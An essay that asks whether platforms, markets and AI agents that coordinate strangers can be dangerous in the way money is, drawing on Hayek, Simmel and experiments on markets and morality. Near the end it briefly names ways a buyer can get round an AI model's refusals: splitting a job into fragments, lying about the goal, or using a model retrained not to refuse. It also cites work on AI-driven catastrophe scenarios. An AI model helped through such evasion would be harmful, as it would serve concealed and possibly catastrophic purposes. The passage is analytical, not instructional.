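# Whether collective human-machine intelligence can be dangerous in the way money is

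## The claim and the ideas behind it

Money lets people who have never met work towards results that none of them planned. A baker can get flour without knowing the farmer who grew the wheat, and neither needs the other's friendship or approval. Prices, law and online work platforms are all coordination mechanisms, which are arrangements that fit the actions of many parties together. Software now does a growing share of this coordination. It splits a job into pieces, finds people or programs to do each piece, and combines the results. Collective human-machine intelligence is the problem-solving ability that many people and machines have when software, markets or organisations link them, beyond what any one of them has alone.

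Some writing on collective intelligence is hopeful. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues that improving it would make societies more resilient to pandemics, nuclear war and much else, because the outcome of almost any crisis depends on how well groups of people perform. A darker view is that collective human-machine intelligence is dangerous in roughly the way money is. The danger would lie in what it lets people do to one another, and would exist even if the system had no goals of its own.

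### The claim in four parts

In its strongest form, the darker view is that anyone with enough money can already buy the effort of strangers without persuading them of anything. This used to be hard because the buyer had to find the strangers, explain the job, supervise them and check the results, but machines are taking over that work. So a buyer can run bigger projects with people who understand less about them. Those people bargain alone and badly, and the buyer keeps most of the gain. Rivals have to adopt the same methods or lose business to those who do. A few of the projects that become feasible could kill millions, for example through an engineered pandemic, in which someone releases a deliberately made or modified pathogen on purpose or by accident. All this can happen without anyone intending the whole of it or any machine acting against its makers.

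That is too much to test at once. It contains four claims:

1. The system lets a buyer direct strangers who do not know the purpose of their work.
2. It lets buyers underpay them.
3. It concentrates rewards on outcomes that nobody chose together.
4. It makes a catastrophe cheaper to bring about, or likelier.

Each of these can be true without the other. A nurse may know what her hospital is for and still earn less than her work adds, because there is no other hospital within fifty miles. A well-paid chemist may not know why a client wants a compound. The claim about catastrophe depends mostly on the direction of strangers and hardly at all on underpayment, since a group planning mass murder would presumably pay the going rate. Good evidence that work platforms pay low wages is therefore not evidence that they make a pandemic more likely.

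The phrase "in the way money is" also makes the claim harder to support than it first appears. Buyers on work platforms pay in money, so money and markets would cause some of the harm one might blame on the platform even without it. We learn something new from the comparison only if the machines add to that harm, whether by lowering a cost or removing a check that ordinary hiring leaves in place.

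### Money, markets and capital

Economists usually define money by its functions. *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), gives the standard three: a store of value, which keeps its worth reasonably well over time; a unit of account, used to state prices in shops and contracts; and a medium of exchange, or means of payment, which people accept because they plan to swap it for something else. In some prisoner-of-war camps of the Second World War, cigarettes were a medium of exchange, and even non-smokers accepted them. Something can serve one function without serving the others. A house, for example, stores value well but is impractical for everyday purchases. In Germany, prices in marks doubled 38 times in the five years after the First World War, and some people began to buy and sell in other currencies.

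The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* traces the list to Aristotle, who held that money is a kind of commodity. McLeay and colleagues think that modern money is instead an IOU that everyone in the economy trusts, but they keep the same three functions, so the comparison with machines doesn't depend on which view is right. Their account of trust is relevant to the comparison, though. A fisherman who takes a farmer's personal IOU has to worry about whether the farmer will pay, and whether the people who owe the farmer will pay the farmer. If he takes money instead, he can stop worrying about all of them. Money therefore makes it possible to deal with strangers, and it works just as well when the stranger's purposes are bad.

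In everyday speech "money" also means wealth, and in political argument it often means the whole economic system. Macmillan's *What Is Money?*, a chapter from an economics textbook, uses the word only for one type of wealth, the assets that people can readily use to make transactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) defines markets as institutions in which individuals or collective agents exchange goods and services. Most markets use money, but barter markets do not. Firms buy and sell in markets, but internally they are typically hierarchies, where managers give instructions rather than bargain. Capital here means the machinery, buildings and other assets that produce further goods and services. Capitalism is the system in which such assets are privately owned, and the Stanford entry notes that markets could in principle exist without it.

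These distinctions matter because the four claims do not all concern the same thing. Directing strangers depends mostly on money as a means of payment. Underpayment arises in particular markets, above all those where workers have few other buyers for their labour. The concentration of rewards depends largely on who owns the capital, which today includes data centres and the models that run in them. Someone who says that "money" does all this is combining three explanations, and a remedy for one problem, such as a minimum wage, may not affect the others.

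The fourth claim also depends on the economic idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, when a mill sells steel to a carmaker, the mill's smoke may drift over a town that had no say in the sale. The usual theorem in favour of markets is that, under certain conditions, they leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. One of those conditions is that there are no externalities. A sale that helped someone start a pandemic would have about the largest externality imaginable, even if the buyer and seller were both content with the price.

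### Three examples of collective human-machine intelligence

On a crowdwork platform, a buyer posts many small jobs, such as labelling a photograph, transcribing a receipt, or judging which of two answers reads better. Software distributes them to people who may live on different continents, compares their answers, rejects the ones that look careless, and pays for the rest. The buyer receives a data set that no single worker could have produced in the time, and perhaps none of the workers knows what it is for.

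In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of thirty cents amounts to a joint estimate that the event has about a thirty per cent chance. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment in which such a market forecast rates of epidemic disease more accurately than an extrapolation of past trends. Some of the traders are now programs. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) proposes that learning agents also take over the market's other functions, such as producing information and settling claims. It warns that contracts "whose incentives encourage harm should not be listed". For example, someone who holds a contract that pays out when a dam fails has a reason to want the dam to fail.

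The last example is a firm whose staff work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's instructions. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls such mixed teams "centaurs". One person may direct many agents, and an agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give each a part, and combine the results. The worker at the end of such a chain, human or not, may be several steps removed from whoever wanted the work done.

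Crowdwork platforms, firms and prediction markets differ in who sets the purpose. The buyer sets it on a crowdwork platform and may keep it secret. Management sets it in a firm, and the staff usually have some idea of what it is. Nobody sets a purpose for a prediction market beyond the question on the contract. So the claim about directing strangers who don't know the purpose fits crowdwork well and firms less well. It hardly applies to prediction markets, whose dangers come from the incentives they create.

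There is some evidence for using the word "intelligence" here. Yang and Sandberg summarise experiments that gave small groups a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to negotiation and mathematics. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variance in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals. But the groups' success depended largely on how their members dealt with one another, for instance by taking roughly equal turns in conversation. Workers on a crowdwork platform may never talk to one another, so whatever ability the platform has must come from something else, mainly the way the software divides the work and combines the answers, and we can't learn about that from these experiments.

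### Markets, firms and AI as one family

Several writers already class AI with markets and firms, which makes comparing it with money sound less odd. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 lecture, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities that people lack on their own. The lecture's abstract, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), also lists markets. He sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships.

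The danger Weyl sees is almost the reverse of the one in the four claims. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because they then lose the feedback that would keep them stable. His model of a better approach is Kaizen, the practice by which Japanese factories after the Second World War gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process so that they could improve their own part of it. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social* describes a second lecture, in which he argued that groups coordinate through common knowledge, meaning what people understand one another to believe as well as what they believe themselves. If that is right, a system that shows each worker one fragment should perform worse than one whose workers are told what the whole system is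 doing. That is mildly reassuring about strangers who work without knowing what their work is for, but a buyer with something to hide may gladly accept poorer work in exchange for secrecy.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also put large AI models in the same family, but by a different argument. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare the models with markets, bureaucracies and print, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. Like Weyl, they think that picturing AI as a rival mind draws attention away from the real problems, including the chance that the models' owners will skim off the gains.

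### Agents and non-agentic systems

Calling a market a superintelligence suggests that it is an agent, which is a person or system that chooses actions in pursuit of its own goals or goals that someone has given it. A thief is an agent. He wants the jewellery, and if the owner locks the door he tries the window. A traffic jam is a non-agentic system. It steers outcomes by making everybody late, but as a whole it has no goal and makes no choices. Each driver has a goal, but none of them is trying to create a jam. The difference matters in practice because police can deter or catch a thief, whereas the only way to deal with a jam is to change what the drivers do, perhaps with a toll or a better train service.

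A crowdwork platform has no aims of its own, but people can use it to pursue theirs, including harmful ones. The claims about directing strangers and underpaying them mostly concern this kind of use. Rewards, however, can become concentrated without anyone intending it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are agents. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes them from markets. A market emerges from the behaviour of many actors and cannot initiate a decision or be held responsible for one, while an AI system has identifiable boundaries and produces particular outputs that a regulator can contest. Farrell and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which an agent must perceive a changing world, revise its picture of that world and devise new goals. In March 2025 they judged that large models were nowhere near meeting it. The broader definition above allows an agent's goals to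 come from someone else, so a program that books freight on a manager's orders is an agent, but the freight market is a non-agentic system. Corporations are harder to classify because they have a single legal standing and, as Evans and colleagues observe, act with a collective agency that no member fully controls.

### Where the argument comes from

No single work appears to make quite this comparison with money, though several come close. One online essay, *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, argues that markets are already more intelligent than unorganised humans and that this is a reason for calm. Another, *Are All Existential Risks Equivalent to a Lack of General Collective Intelligence?*, compares collective intelligence with money but, as its title suggests, sees the danger in having too little collective intelligence. The Brooklyn Rail's *social debraining*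 (2026) raises a similar concern to the claim here, describing corporate decision-making tuned to profit as a "blind automaton" that has slipped out of human control. However, it is an opinion essay chiefly about who gets to do the thinking at work, and it does not argue that such a system could cause a deliberate catastrophe. Berry (2026), in *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, draws the closest formal parallel, comparing how a price makes unlike goods comparable with how a language model turns unlike words into positions in one geometric space. His subject is the nature of abstract thought, and he does not discuss harm.

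The argument draws on several literatures, including some ideas developed for other purposes. Most of what can be said about directing strangers and underpaying them comes from the economics of money and labour markets. On the concentration of rewards, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), for example, explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. But that scenario assumes human-level AI, which a platform full of human workers does not require, so evidence for one cannot simply be applied to the other. The idea that a catastrophe needs no culprit owes much to *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine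 being the cause.

A more recent paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), agrees that large failures can happen with no one in charge. Systems that share models or data can make the same mistake at the same time, and other systems that depend on them can pass it on. The paper also sets a standard of proof, at least for disasters in which a single action starts a cascade. A claim about such a disaster must specify the action, how the failure would spread, and which barriers would have to fail. The claim about catastrophe should meet the same standard. For an engineered pandemic, this would mean naming the task that a work platform or AI agent makes easier, the steps remaining between that task and a release, and the suppliers, laboratories and officials who would all have to miss what was happening.

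## How money coordinates strangers, and the harm it can do

Strangers worked for one another long before there was software to organise them, mostly by responding to prices. The classic account of how this works is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central planning, starting from the fact that useful economic knowledge is scattered. A planning board can hire good scientists, but it will not know that a steamer is about to leave port half empty, or that a machine in some workshop stands idle. The people who do know such things know very little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that, beyond what they already know, they need little more than prices to fit their decisions in with everyone else's.

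### A shortage of tin

Suppose that a tin mine closes, or that somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The few people who hear of it first compete for the available tin, and the price goes up. A manufacturer on another continent sees the higher price and uses less tin or switches to another material, while anyone with a spare source of tin has a reason to sell. Switching raises the price of the other material, so its users economise too. The change spreads to the substitutes for that material, and to the things people make from any of these materials. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without anyone ordering them to, and perhaps a handful know why. Hayek compared the producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He admitted that the adjustments are never perfect, and that the system works less well when prices are slow to move.

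Hayek thought it "very significant" that the cause of the tin shortage makes no difference. He was thinking of a lost mine or a new use for tin, but the point also holds for uses he would have hated. If the new demand came from a secret weapons factory, the manufacturer would economise in the same way, which would free up tin for the factory. The manufacturer could not object, because he would not know the factory existed.

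This is less useful to a malicious buyer than it sounds. The tin users are adjusting to a shortage, not carrying out his plan. If he wants a particular device, he still has to find people who can make the parts, tell them enough for the parts to fit, and check what they deliver. Prices help him with standard inputs, which he can buy without explaining himself. If he buys only a little, the price doesn't even move. For everything else he needs contracts or employees, which means revealing something about what he is doing.

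### Four properties of money

Money has four properties that let a buyer get further with it than he could with goods, favours or appeals to loyalty.

Money's most obvious property is that it buys almost anything. Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1978; first published in German in 1900), called it the tool with the greatest number of unpredictable uses. A worker can hardly ever transfer his skill to another trade, whereas the owner of money can nearly always move it, at worst with some loss. Simmel concluded that a sum of money is worth slightly more than anything it could buy, since its owner can also choose what to buy and when. This choice is valuable to a buyer with a long and uncertain project, because he can pay for a different approach if one fails, while someone who has spent years collecting specialised machinery is more or less stuck with it. But money can't buy everything,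 because every society keeps some things off the market.

Money also carries little information about where it came from or what it is for. Simmel wrote that it has no "certificate of origin", and his best example is bribery. An official who accepts land or a herd of cattle cannot hide it from the neighbours, but he can slip a banknote into his pocket. Simmel also noticed that the official can pretend even to himself that nothing has happened, since nothing about the money ties it to the deed. An ordinary-looking payment may likewise help a worker ignore doubts about a job.

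This property is weaker than it was in 1900. Cash is still nearly anonymous, but a bank transfer leaves a record of who paid whom, and investigators can often obtain it. Simmel himself pointed out that the law had begun to require governments and corporations to publish their accounts because money is so easy to conceal. But a technician who receives a transfer from a company she has never heard of learns only the company's name and the amount, not what the company will do with her work.

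People can also store money and pool it. Ten thousand supporters who each give an hour of unskilled help cannot do an hour of skilled chemistry, but if each gives twenty euros, they can hire a chemist for a long time. Simmel described money as one of the ways a culture brings great forces together at a single point, and compared it to gunpowder, which produces an enormous effect for very little muscular effort. Savings also allow a group to wait, when it would otherwise have to act before its members' enthusiasm ran out.

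Finally, money passes between people who do not trust each other, which is why the fisherman was better off with money than with a farmer's IOU. Simmel explained that a sale for money involves a third party, the community that will accept the money afterwards. The seller can deal with a buyer she does not trust as long as she trusts that community. Simmel quoted the inscription on the coins of Malta, *non aes sed fides*, roughly "not bronze but trust". He also described the great banking houses of early modern Europe, such as the Fuggers, who financed the struggle between the Habsburgs and the French crown. Everyone mistrusted them, including the rulers who borrowed from them, yet even a ruler whose enemy they had financed would come to them for a loan.

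This last property has limits. Money removes the seller's worry about whether the payment is worth having, but she still has to worry about whether a buyer who promises to pay on Friday will do so, and the buyer about whether the work is any good. People usually deal with these worries through reputation, supervision and the courts. Even a rich buyer has trouble using these if his purpose is criminal. He can hardly sue a supplier for sending him the wrong thing, and he may be reluctant to let a supervisor see the whole project.

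### A trade that harms outsiders

These properties can do harm through externalities, not in themselves. Suppose a worker values the effort a job takes at 10, so she will accept anything above that. The buyer pays her 25 for a result worth 40 to him. Each gains 15, for a private gain of 30, but the job also harms outsiders by 100. People are worse off by 70 overall, yet the trade goes ahead because only the worker and the buyer have to agree to it, and both gain.

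The outsiders lose 100 whatever the wage is. Any wage between 10 and 40 leaves both the buyer and the worker better off, and the wage only determines how they split the gain of 30. If the buyer paid 35, the worker would keep 25 and he would keep 5. If he had monopsony power, the power to pay workers less than their work adds because they cannot easily go elsewhere, he might push her wage down to 12.

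In principle, the outsiders could pay the parties to give up the trade. They stand to lose 100, and slightly more than 30 would be enough to persuade both parties. But the outsiders would first have to learn of the plan, find one another and agree on who pays what, which is hopeless when they number in the millions. A government could instead fine the parties. If the fine were certain, 31 would be enough to stop the trade, even though the harm is 100. But if the authorities catch only one offender in five, a fine of 100 costs the parties 20 on average, so they would still trade. The fine would have to exceed 150. Fines would not work for an engineered pandemic, because nobody could pay one on that scale and a buyer who expects to die may not care about being fined.

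The outsiders' remaining protection is the worker's conscience. Suppose she learns about the harm and would want another 35 to take part in it. Her lowest acceptable price is now 45, which is more than the job is worth to the buyer, so there is no deal and the outsiders are protected without police or courts. The buyer can try to keep her from finding out, which is easier when the payment reveals nothing about the harm, or look for someone who minds less. He may not need to do either if people who spend their days buying and selling come to mind less anyway. Economists have tested that last idea in the laboratory.

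### Do markets weaken moral restraint?

The best-known test is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. They gave people in Bonn the chance to earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. The instructions, partly reprinted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), described a healthy young mouse with about two years to live.

*Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) reports that 787 people took part in Falk and Szech's experiment. Some chose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse, and 45.9 per cent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as "buyer" and "seller", over how to divide 20 euros. If they agreed, the mouse died. If they didn't, it lived and they got nothing. In these pairs, 72.2 per cent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* puts the figure at 76 per cent in a larger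 market with nine sellers and seven buyers, where prices also fell a long way. When Falk and Szech ran a similar comparison with goods that raised no moral question, the differences were small.

The rise of 26 percentage points is large, but it comes from small groups. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 124 people decided alone and 72 bargained in pairs, so the 72.2 per cent describes only a few dozen sellers. *Markets Tempt*, a short web commentary, quotes Falk and Szech as reporting that 22.2 per cent of traders in the pairs and 24.1 per cent in the larger market never traded. In another version, in which people decided alone from a list of rising prices, 27.1 per cent refused even 50 euros. Since these refusal rates are similar, bargaining seems mostly to have lowered the price accepted by people who were already willing to trade.

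Breyer and Weimann thought the experiment supported the opposite conclusion. Someone buying chocolate in a supermarket sees a price and decides, without haggling, whether the fair-trade bar is worth the extra money. That is much more like choosing alone between 10 euros and a mouse's life than like bargaining over a fixed sum. On that reading, people behaved better when their choice most resembled a typical market decision.

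Breyer and Weimann also objected to the measure, arguing that if the mice are what matters, one should count dead mice. The shares killed were nearly the same, at 45.9 per cent when people decided alone and 47.7 per cent in the pairs. Falk and Szech answered that a deal takes two people, so if bargaining had changed nobody, they would have expected both traders to be willing to accept 10 euros or less in only 21.1 per cent of pairs (45.9 per cent of 45.9 per cent). Breyer and Weimann replied that someone who would settle for 4 euros can strike a deal with someone who wants 16. They were right that 21.1 per cent is too low, but the figure also has a ceiling. If 27.1 per cent of people would refuse any sum on offer, at most 53 per cent of random pairs could agree. The actual 47.7 per cent falls between the two, fairly near the top, and doesn't clearly favour either side.

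Their remaining complaint was that too much changed at once. The people in pairs bargained over the price, shared responsibility with another person and played ten rounds, of which the experimenters paid out only one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tried to separate some of these changes in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*. The mice in Bonn were surplus animals due to die anyway, and Bartling and colleagues chose a different victim. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Of 62 people the experimenters asked separately, 61 expected most others to call taking the money socially inappropriate.

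In the main experiment by Bartling and colleagues, 604 people made decisions either by bargaining in a market or without one, and either once or ten times. Comparing a single decision with ten rounds of bargaining, the researchers found the same effect as Falk and Szech, but they concluded that repetition caused it rather than the market. The scoring may partly explain this. Falk and Szech used each seller's lowest price over all ten rounds, so a seller who gave in once counted as willing.

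This result counts against the claim that markets corrupt people, but it still leaves some reason for concern. Much paid work is repetitive, and a worker who does a slightly harmful task every day may come to mind it less, whether or not a market is involved. The original experiment also could not show a lasting change. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objected that the phrase "markets erode morals" suggests a permanent effect on how people think, which the evidence did not support.

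### Forty-five experiments at once

It is hard to know how much the result of one small experiment depends on the mouse, the bargaining rules or the scoring. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They received 95 designs, picked 50 at random and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 people recruited online to these designs, about 400 to each.

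In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they earned an extra 70 pence for reporting more correct answers than a rival. The measure of immorality was how much they exaggerated. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Just over half of the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured donations or generosity to other players.

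On average, competition made people behave slightly worse. The effect was about −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person under competition would rank at about the 47th percentile of people who weren't competing. The estimate shrank to about −0.066 when Huber and colleagues allowed for four designs in which people had dropped out unevenly. There was no clear negative effect among the half of the designs that the teams had rated as better.

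Results also varied across the designs by more than chance would explain. Four gave strong evidence that competition makes behaviour worse, and one gave strong evidence that it makes behaviour better. Huber and colleagues calculated that a team running a single design of this kind could expect a result anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. The mouse experiment is therefore weak evidence, however one interprets it. The 45 designs tested competition, which is only one feature of markets, and their participants played online against strangers for small sums. Still, they are much better evidence than any single earlier experiment, and they suggest that the average effect is real but small.

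### The case for markets

An older and more cheerful view, which Huber and colleagues trace to Adam Smith, is that commerce civilises people. A merchant who cheats his customers loses them, and people who trade with strangers every day have some reason to learn to treat them decently. The best-known modern support comes from work by Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) across many cultures. As Bartling and colleagues summarise it, concern for fairness tends to be stronger in societies that are more integrated into markets. This is a correlation, so it has several possible explanations. Markets may teach fairness, societies in which people already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to build markets, or something else, such as a working legal system, may encourage both.

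The material benefits are harder to dispute. Bartling and colleagues, who were looking for harmful side effects, do not doubt that the widespread use of markets has brought many societies unprecedented material well-being. Extreme poverty fell steeply in China and much of the rest of Asia in the decades when governments there gave markets a larger role. Public health, schooling and state investment improved too, so not all of the gain is due to markets, but few economists think it would have happened without them. Anyone who calls money dangerous has to weigh the danger against these benefits. A rule that made it much harder for strangers to do business would also do harm, mainly to poor people.

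### Why none of this measures catastrophic risk

These findings do not settle the question about catastrophe, because the experimenters told participants exactly what harm they were doing. The worry about directing strangers is that the workers will not know what harm they are doing. Even a scrupulous person can make a weapon part if she believes it is for a dairy, and no experiment on moral restraint would detect that problem.

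The experiments also measure what people do on average, whereas a catastrophe might need only a few unusual people. A small change in the average can have a larger effect at the extremes. If moral restraint followed a bell curve and competition shifted the whole curve down by 0.086 standard deviations, the number of people more than three standard deviations below the old average would rise by about a third. This calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from the middle, and that exaggerating a puzzle score for 70 pence reflects the same trait as willingness to help with mass murder, but nobody has shown either. Willingness is also not enough to cause a catastrophe, because most people who would do something terrible don't know how.

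The evidence of benefits has a similar gap. Poverty figures cover only the years since people began collecting them. A technology or institution could raise incomes every year for a century while raising the yearly chance of a disaster from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, and the figures would most likely show only the higher incomes. Falling poverty is an excellent reason to value markets, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether they make rare disasters more likely.

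### Whether money only carries out people's wishes

A defender of money can accept all of this and still object that the comparison blames the wrong thing. On this view, money only transmits the wishes of the people who hold it. If somebody pays for a murder, the fault lies with the person who wanted it and the person who did it, and without money they would have found another way, so a society with bad outcomes should worry about what its members want.

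Markets are not agents. *A market is a neural network*, an online essay, accepts this but still finds reason to worry about them. It argues that demand travels back through a chain of firms as money, much as a correction travels back through a neural network in training, and that each firm then adjusts what it makes. On this account, the whole system gets better at supplying whatever people will pay for, whether or not it is good for them, and also uncovers wants they did not know they had. The essay's examples include opium and endlessly scrolling screens. It concedes that the results so far have been mostly good, and a reader who commented on it thought the analogy with neural networks failed altogether. But the worry about wants doesn't depend on the analogy, because firms do look for new things that people will pay for, and sellers help to create some of the wants that people spend money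 on.

The stronger reply is that money changes which wishes people can act on. Simmel observed that when firearms were new, money moved weapons from knights and citizens to mercenaries. Previously, a prince who wanted a war needed men who owed him service or believed in his cause, and some of them might refuse. With enough money, he needed only men who wanted to be paid. He may have wanted the war just as much before, but money changed how many people had to agree to it and why they agreed.

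Simmel also doubted that people's wishes stay the same when their means change. People who have a powerful tool tend to think of new uses for it. His example was armies that dynasties raised against foreign enemies and then used in politics at home. The defender is therefore wrong that people would simply have found another way. Some would have, but others would have failed to find enough helpers or never thought of the project.

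This reply has a limit, because money also helps people act on good wishes. The same payments that could hire a poisoner also hire police officers, nurses and vaccine researchers, and far more people want to prevent a pandemic than to cause one. The larger and richer side would presumably win nearly every time if both sides gained equally from money, but they may not. Protection against disease is a positive externality. Someone who pays to monitor a city's sewage for new viruses protects millions of people who pay nothing. He can't charge them, so private buyers will tend to fund too little of this protection. The buyer of an attack doesn't have this problem, because he doesn't need anyone else to share the cost.

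## How human-machine systems direct the work of strangers

A factory owner used to pay foremen and clerks to find workers, explain the job and check the result, and these foremen and clerks usually had a fair idea of what the factory made. Work platforms and AI agents can now do much of this work. Someone who buys labor this way spends less on foremen and clerks, and fewer people know what the labor is for.

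### One job from start to finish

Suppose a charity with three employees wants to map which of a city's 4,000 shops a wheelchair user can enter. An employee or, increasingly, a language model first splits the goal into tasks. Someone has to go to each shop and photograph the entrance. Then an image model, or another person anywhere in the world, has to look at the photograph and answer questions such as whether there is a step and whether the door looks wide enough.

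Next the charity sets prices, perhaps 2 dollars for a photograph and 3 cents for a set of answers. The platform's software shows the photography tasks to people who live nearby, and the questions to whoever has logged in and has a good record. If nobody takes a task, the charity raises the price. The photographs cost 8,000 dollars in all, and the answers cost 360 dollars if three people look at each photograph.

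The software then compares the three answers, because it can't directly check whether a shop has a step. If each worker is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. But their mistakes may well be related, since a shadow that looks like a step could mislead all three. Finally, the software puts the answers on a map, which the workers may never see.

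The workers lose sight of the purpose at the first step, when someone turns the goal into tasks. A task has to include what the worker needs to do it, and the worker usually doesn't need to know the reason. For example, a property company looking for struggling shopkeepers to buy out could post the task "Photograph the entrance of this shop", and workers could complete it without being told why.

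The later steps make the purpose harder to work out. Nobody can tell it from the price. Routing sends neighbouring tasks to different people, so no worker sees the pattern that would be obvious to someone who saw all 4,000 tasks. The check compares answers with one another and gives workers no way to raise a concern. A worker with doubts can skip the task, but the software will offer it to somebody else, so skipping it only delays the buyer's photograph a little.

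How much workers can guess about the purpose of their work depends on the job. In *Work the new digital sweatshops*, a 2009 opinion piece for Newsweek, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described how callers looking for their families swamped a Red Cross hotline after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. LiveOps, a company that directs freelance call agents over the internet, found 300 people within three hours to answer the phones, and a few days later they had handled more than 17,000 calls. These strangers worked under remote direction, but they couldn't take such a call without learning what it was about. A worker who compares two photographs for a cent learns almost nothing about the purpose of the task. Even a skilled worker may not learn it. Zittrain also described a site where companies offer prizes of up to about 20,000 dollars for solutions to scientific problems, and a chemist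 could win one without finding out why the company wanted the answer.

Weyl points out that people do better work when they understand the whole. For example, a photographer who knew about the wheelchair map would walk round the corner and photograph the ramp at the side entrance, while one who knew only the instruction would go home. A buyer with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to explain what the work is for, although many don't bother.

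### Why large models resemble markets and bureaucracies

A task description leaves things out, and so do most of the devices that large societies use to organise themselves. Farrell and colleagues rely heavily on this fact when they class AI models with markets and bureaucracies. Hayek's tin users could adjust to a shortage because the price compressed the closed mine, the substitutes and everybody's plans into one number, though nobody could work out from that number that a mine had closed. A government office does something similar when it sorts people by age, income and household size. Officials can then deal with millions of people by rule, but they ignore whatever isn't on the form. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", a computing term for compression that permanently discards detail.

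On this argument, large models are lossy summaries of what people have written, drawn and photographed. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text to estimate which words tend to follow which. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the work of the tens of thousands of people whom AI companies pay to rate the models' answers. He will never meet any of these people, just as someone who uses tin will never meet the miner.

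Farrell and colleagues add that both a library catalogue and a model summarise, but people can also use a model to rearrange what it summarises, for instance by turning an ornate essay into plain language. The same ability lets a buyer turn a vague wish into a list of instructions for strangers, which used to require somebody who knew the trade.

Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building. Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that models, too, tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. If so, a model should be good at organising a job that resembles thousands of others and bad at organising one that nobody has written about, which would give some protection against the most unusual projects.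 But their judgement may fit newer models less well.

Even an honest buyer cannot put his purpose into a price, but he can explain it to a model in ordinary language, and the model may infer a purpose he has kept back. Workers on a platform don't know the purpose because the buyer, or the model working for him, left it out of the task, so compression alone doesn't explain their ignorance.

### Where the likeness to money fails

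Each of the four properties that make money useful to a buyer has a rough counterpart in a human-machine system.

| Money | Human-machine system | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| It buys almost anything. | One account can order photographs, translations, phone calls and errands. | A model can refuse a task, and a platform can ban a type of job. |
| It carries little information about its origin or purpose. | Workers see the task and often not the reason for it. | The platform keeps records of who posted what and when. |
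| People can store it and pool it. | Software combines small contributions from thousands of workers. | Nobody can save up effort. The buyer saves money and buys the effort later. |
| It passes between people who do not trust each other. | The platform holds the payment, checks the work and publishes ratings. | Both sides have to trust the platform, which can close their accounts. |

The most important difference from money may be that a platform can store the text of every task and the account that posted it, while a banknote carries no record of its past owners. Often only the buyer and the company that runs the platform can see all the tasks together. If 4,000 harmless-looking tasks add up to something alarming, the company could in principle notice, but it would have to look, and a careful buyer can spread his tasks over several accounts or platforms.

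Refusal is a less certain protection. AI developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, a safeguard that money lacks. But a model given one fragment of a job has as little basis for refusing as a human worker would. A model that splits up the job, as the old foreman did, has to be given the goal, so it might refuse a harmful one. The buyer can get around this by splitting the job himself, lying about the goal, or using a model that someone has retrained not to refuse. Whether machines make concealment easier therefore depends partly on which step the buyer gives them.

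### Identifying protesters for a few cents

Zittrain had worried about hidden purposes before his Newsweek article. In *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (Zittrain, 2008), he pointed out that people who join a tobacco company know what it sells and can weigh that before accepting the job, but people who do small tasks for an unnamed buyer cannot judge whether the work is right or wrong. He had one real case, in which spammers got people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The people solving them did not know whom they were helping.

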